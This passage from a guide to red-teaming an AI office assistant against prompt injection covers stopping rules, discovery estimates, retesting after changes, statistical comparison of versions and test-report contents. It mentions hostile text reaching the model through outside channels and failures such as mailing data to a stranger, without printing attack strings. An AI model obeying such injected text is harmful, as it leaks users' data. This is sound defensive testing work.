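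Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 recorded coding-agent sessions, with failures sorted into 538 categories. At a 10% threshold and 95% confidence, it stopped after 3,045 sessions on average. Another version relied mainly on a cheap, imperfect labeller and checked only a sample of its labels against reference labels. It needed 896 reference labels, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

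The 10% threshold still allows almost half of future failures to be of an unseen kind, because at most about 21% of the sessions counted as failures. A coding agent with hundreds of ways to fail also needs many sessions to meet it, and an assistant that rarely fails would need far fewer.

### A stopping rule

No single figure is enough to justify stopping. The tester and the firm can agree on a rule before the first run, with limits that suit the system. For the office assistant, they might stop when all of these conditions hold:

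1. Test text from every channel open to outsiders has reached a model's context, and the tester has tried every pairing of such a channel with a sink that the firm considers serious.
2. In the fresh runs without feedback, the discovery estimate is below 5%, and someone has read every trace that occurred only once.
3. No known failure is still unfixed, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is below the firm's limit for each important channel.

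They also set a budget. If the money runs out first, the tester stops and reports which conditions the campaign didn't meet.

The 500 runs don't satisfy this rule, even if none of them failed. The discovery estimate is 6%, and the overall failure bound of 0.6% doesn't show how little testing each channel received. If the tester divided the runs evenly among the 17 channels, each got about 29, which gives an upper bound of about 10% on each channel's failure rate. Meeting a 1% limit for mail would take 299 independent clean runs on mail alone.

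The tester can also estimate what more runs would achieve. Böhme gives a formula for the discovery estimate after m further runs:

U(n + m) = (f₁/n) × (nf₀ / (nf₀ + f₁))ᵐ⁺¹.

Here f₀ = f₁²/(2f₂) is the estimated number of traces still missing, as in AgentAssay's path estimate. If 15 traces have occurred exactly twice, f₀ is 900/30 = 30. Getting from 6% to 5% then takes about 90 more runs, and getting to 3% takes about 350. At an assumed €0.50 per run, those 350 runs would cost €175 and reveal about 15 new traces. Ecologists advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample, so the tester shouldn't use this formula to predict the result of 5,000 more runs.

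*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) describes a similar rule for conventional fuzzers, where a campaign stops when it finds fewer than, say, 10 new branches in 15 minutes. For an agent, new traces per €100 would be a more useful rate, because most of the cost comes from model calls and human checking.

### Changes that call for a new test

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. Even for conventional software, Böhme's estimates apply only to campaigns of the same length with the same program, fuzzer and seeds. An agent can change even if no one at the firm edits its code.

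| Change | What may be different | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The response to text from any channel | Everything that uses the real model |
| System prompt | Choice of tools, and refusals | The fresh sample across all channels, and saved failures |
| Tool schema | The arguments the model writes | That tool's limits and invalid values, and tasks that use it |
| External server | Descriptions, results and error messages | That server's channels, with every sink they can reach |
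| Permissions | The sinks within reach of each channel | Every channel paired with the new sink, and the remaining restrictions |
| Stored memory | The text in every new session | A sample of ordinary and hostile tasks with a copy of the current notes |

A script run at the start of each day can detect most of these changes by comparing the model's identifier, the system prompt, the tool schemas and the external servers' descriptions with the copies from the last test. It can't detect when a provider changes the model unannounced and keeps the same identifier, so the firm should also run a small fixed set of tests every week.

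Stored memory needs to be retested on a schedule because it changes with daily use. The firm could do this every month or after every 200 new notes, whichever comes first.

After a fix, the tester should rerun the inputs that used to fail, but passing them isn't enough, because the developer may have fixed only those wordings. New inputs of the same kind are a better test, though it may take many of them. By the method in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), it takes 458 clean runs to shift the odds by a factor of ten towards a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1%. Fifty clean runs are therefore almost no evidence for a firm's claim that it has halved a 1% failure rate.

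### Comparing two versions

Suppose the old version of the assistant failed in 3 of 200 runs, and the version with a new model failed in 10 of 200. The failure rate rose from 1.5% to 5%, but chance could explain some or all of the difference.

A two-proportion z-test compares the difference with the spread that chance would produce. The combined failure rate is 13/400, or 3.25%, so the standard error is

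√(0.0325 × 0.9675 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0177.

The difference of 0.035 is 1.97 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 4.8%. This is just below the usual 5% level, so a tester using the z-test would call the difference statistically significant.

Fisher's exact test gives 8.7%, which isn't significant. It takes the 13 failures as given and calculates how often chance would divide them between the versions at least as unevenly as 3 to 10. The results differ because the z-test approximates the counts with a bell curve, which is inaccurate for so few failures. Fisher's test avoids the approximation but tends to miss real differences.

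The tester shouldn't pick whichever test gives the more convenient answer. The data are compatible with anything from no increase to an increase of about 7.6 percentage points. Even if the true rates were 1.5% and 5%, the z-test would detect the difference only about half the time with 200 runs per version. The sensible course is to keep the old version in service, if possible, and find out more.

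The tester should read the ten failures first. If the new version mailed the price list to a stranger, the firm has to fix that regardless of the p-value. If all ten are meetings booked for the wrong hour, it may be better to run more tests.

The tester needs about 460 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.5% to 5% with Fisher's test. These should be new runs, because including the suspicious result that prompted the second test would bias the answer. The tester should alternate between the versions so that an outage or a change at a provider affects both.

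Giving both versions the same inputs can make the comparison clearer, but it requires a different test, one that counts only the inputs on which exactly one version failed. Suppose the first comparison had run both versions once on each of the same 200 emails. If the new version failed on the three emails the old one failed on, plus seven others, the split is 7 to 0, and an exact test gives a p-value of 1.6%. If the two versions failed on entirely different emails, the split is 10 to 3, and the p-value is 9.2%. Both cases have the same totals, so the tester has to keep each version's result for each email.

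None of these tests is valid if the 200 runs are 20 emails repeated ten times each, because repeats of the same email aren't independent. Comparing each channel separately can also produce false alarms. With 17 independent channels, each tested at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one will look significantly different when nothing has changed is up to 58%.

The rest of the procedure has to stay the same too. Kaur points out that a measured failure rate depends on the scoring rule, the threat model, and how the tester samples and elicits failures, as well as on the model. If the firm has replaced its judge model since the first test, the new judge should grade the old traces before anyone compares the rates.

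### What a test report must record

The report and its attached files need enough detail for another tester to check the conclusions, repeat the test or compare it with a later version.

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| System | Model identifier, settings and dates; harness version; full system prompt; tool schemas; external servers' descriptions; permissions; starting contents of the notes and other stores |
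| Scope | The dated inventory, the assumed attacker, and every channel, tool and sink left untested |
| Inputs | Seeds, generator and its version, random seeds, share of runs per channel, and any use of feedback |
| Environment | Stubs, network restrictions, the check that they worked, and how the tester reset the state |
| Oracle | Every rule, the judge model and its prompt, and its misses and false alarms on runs labelled by people |
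| Runs | Numbers planned, completed, undelivered and excluded, with reasons; repeats per input; complete traces |
| Results | Failures and runs per channel, upper bounds, the definition of a distinct trace, and the numbers seen once and twice |
| Stopping | The rule and its date, the condition or budget that ended the campaign, and the total cost |
| Failures | The input and its history of mutations, the trace, the failure rate on reruns, and the state of any fix |

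The report should list undelivered and excluded runs, because omitting them can change the result. If 60 of 500 hostile emails never reached the model, the test has 440 runs. The report should also include campaigns that the tester abandoned, since a third campaign that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety if the first two found some.

Working attack texts and private data don't belong in a widely shared report. The tester can keep them in a restricted archive and give each one an identifier in the report, so that an authorized reviewer can find the exact input.

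The complete traces will probably stay useful longest. A provider may withdraw the model within a year, and nobody could then repeat the runs exactly. A reviewer with the traces could still apply a stricter oracle, reclassify the tool calls and recalculate every figure in the report.
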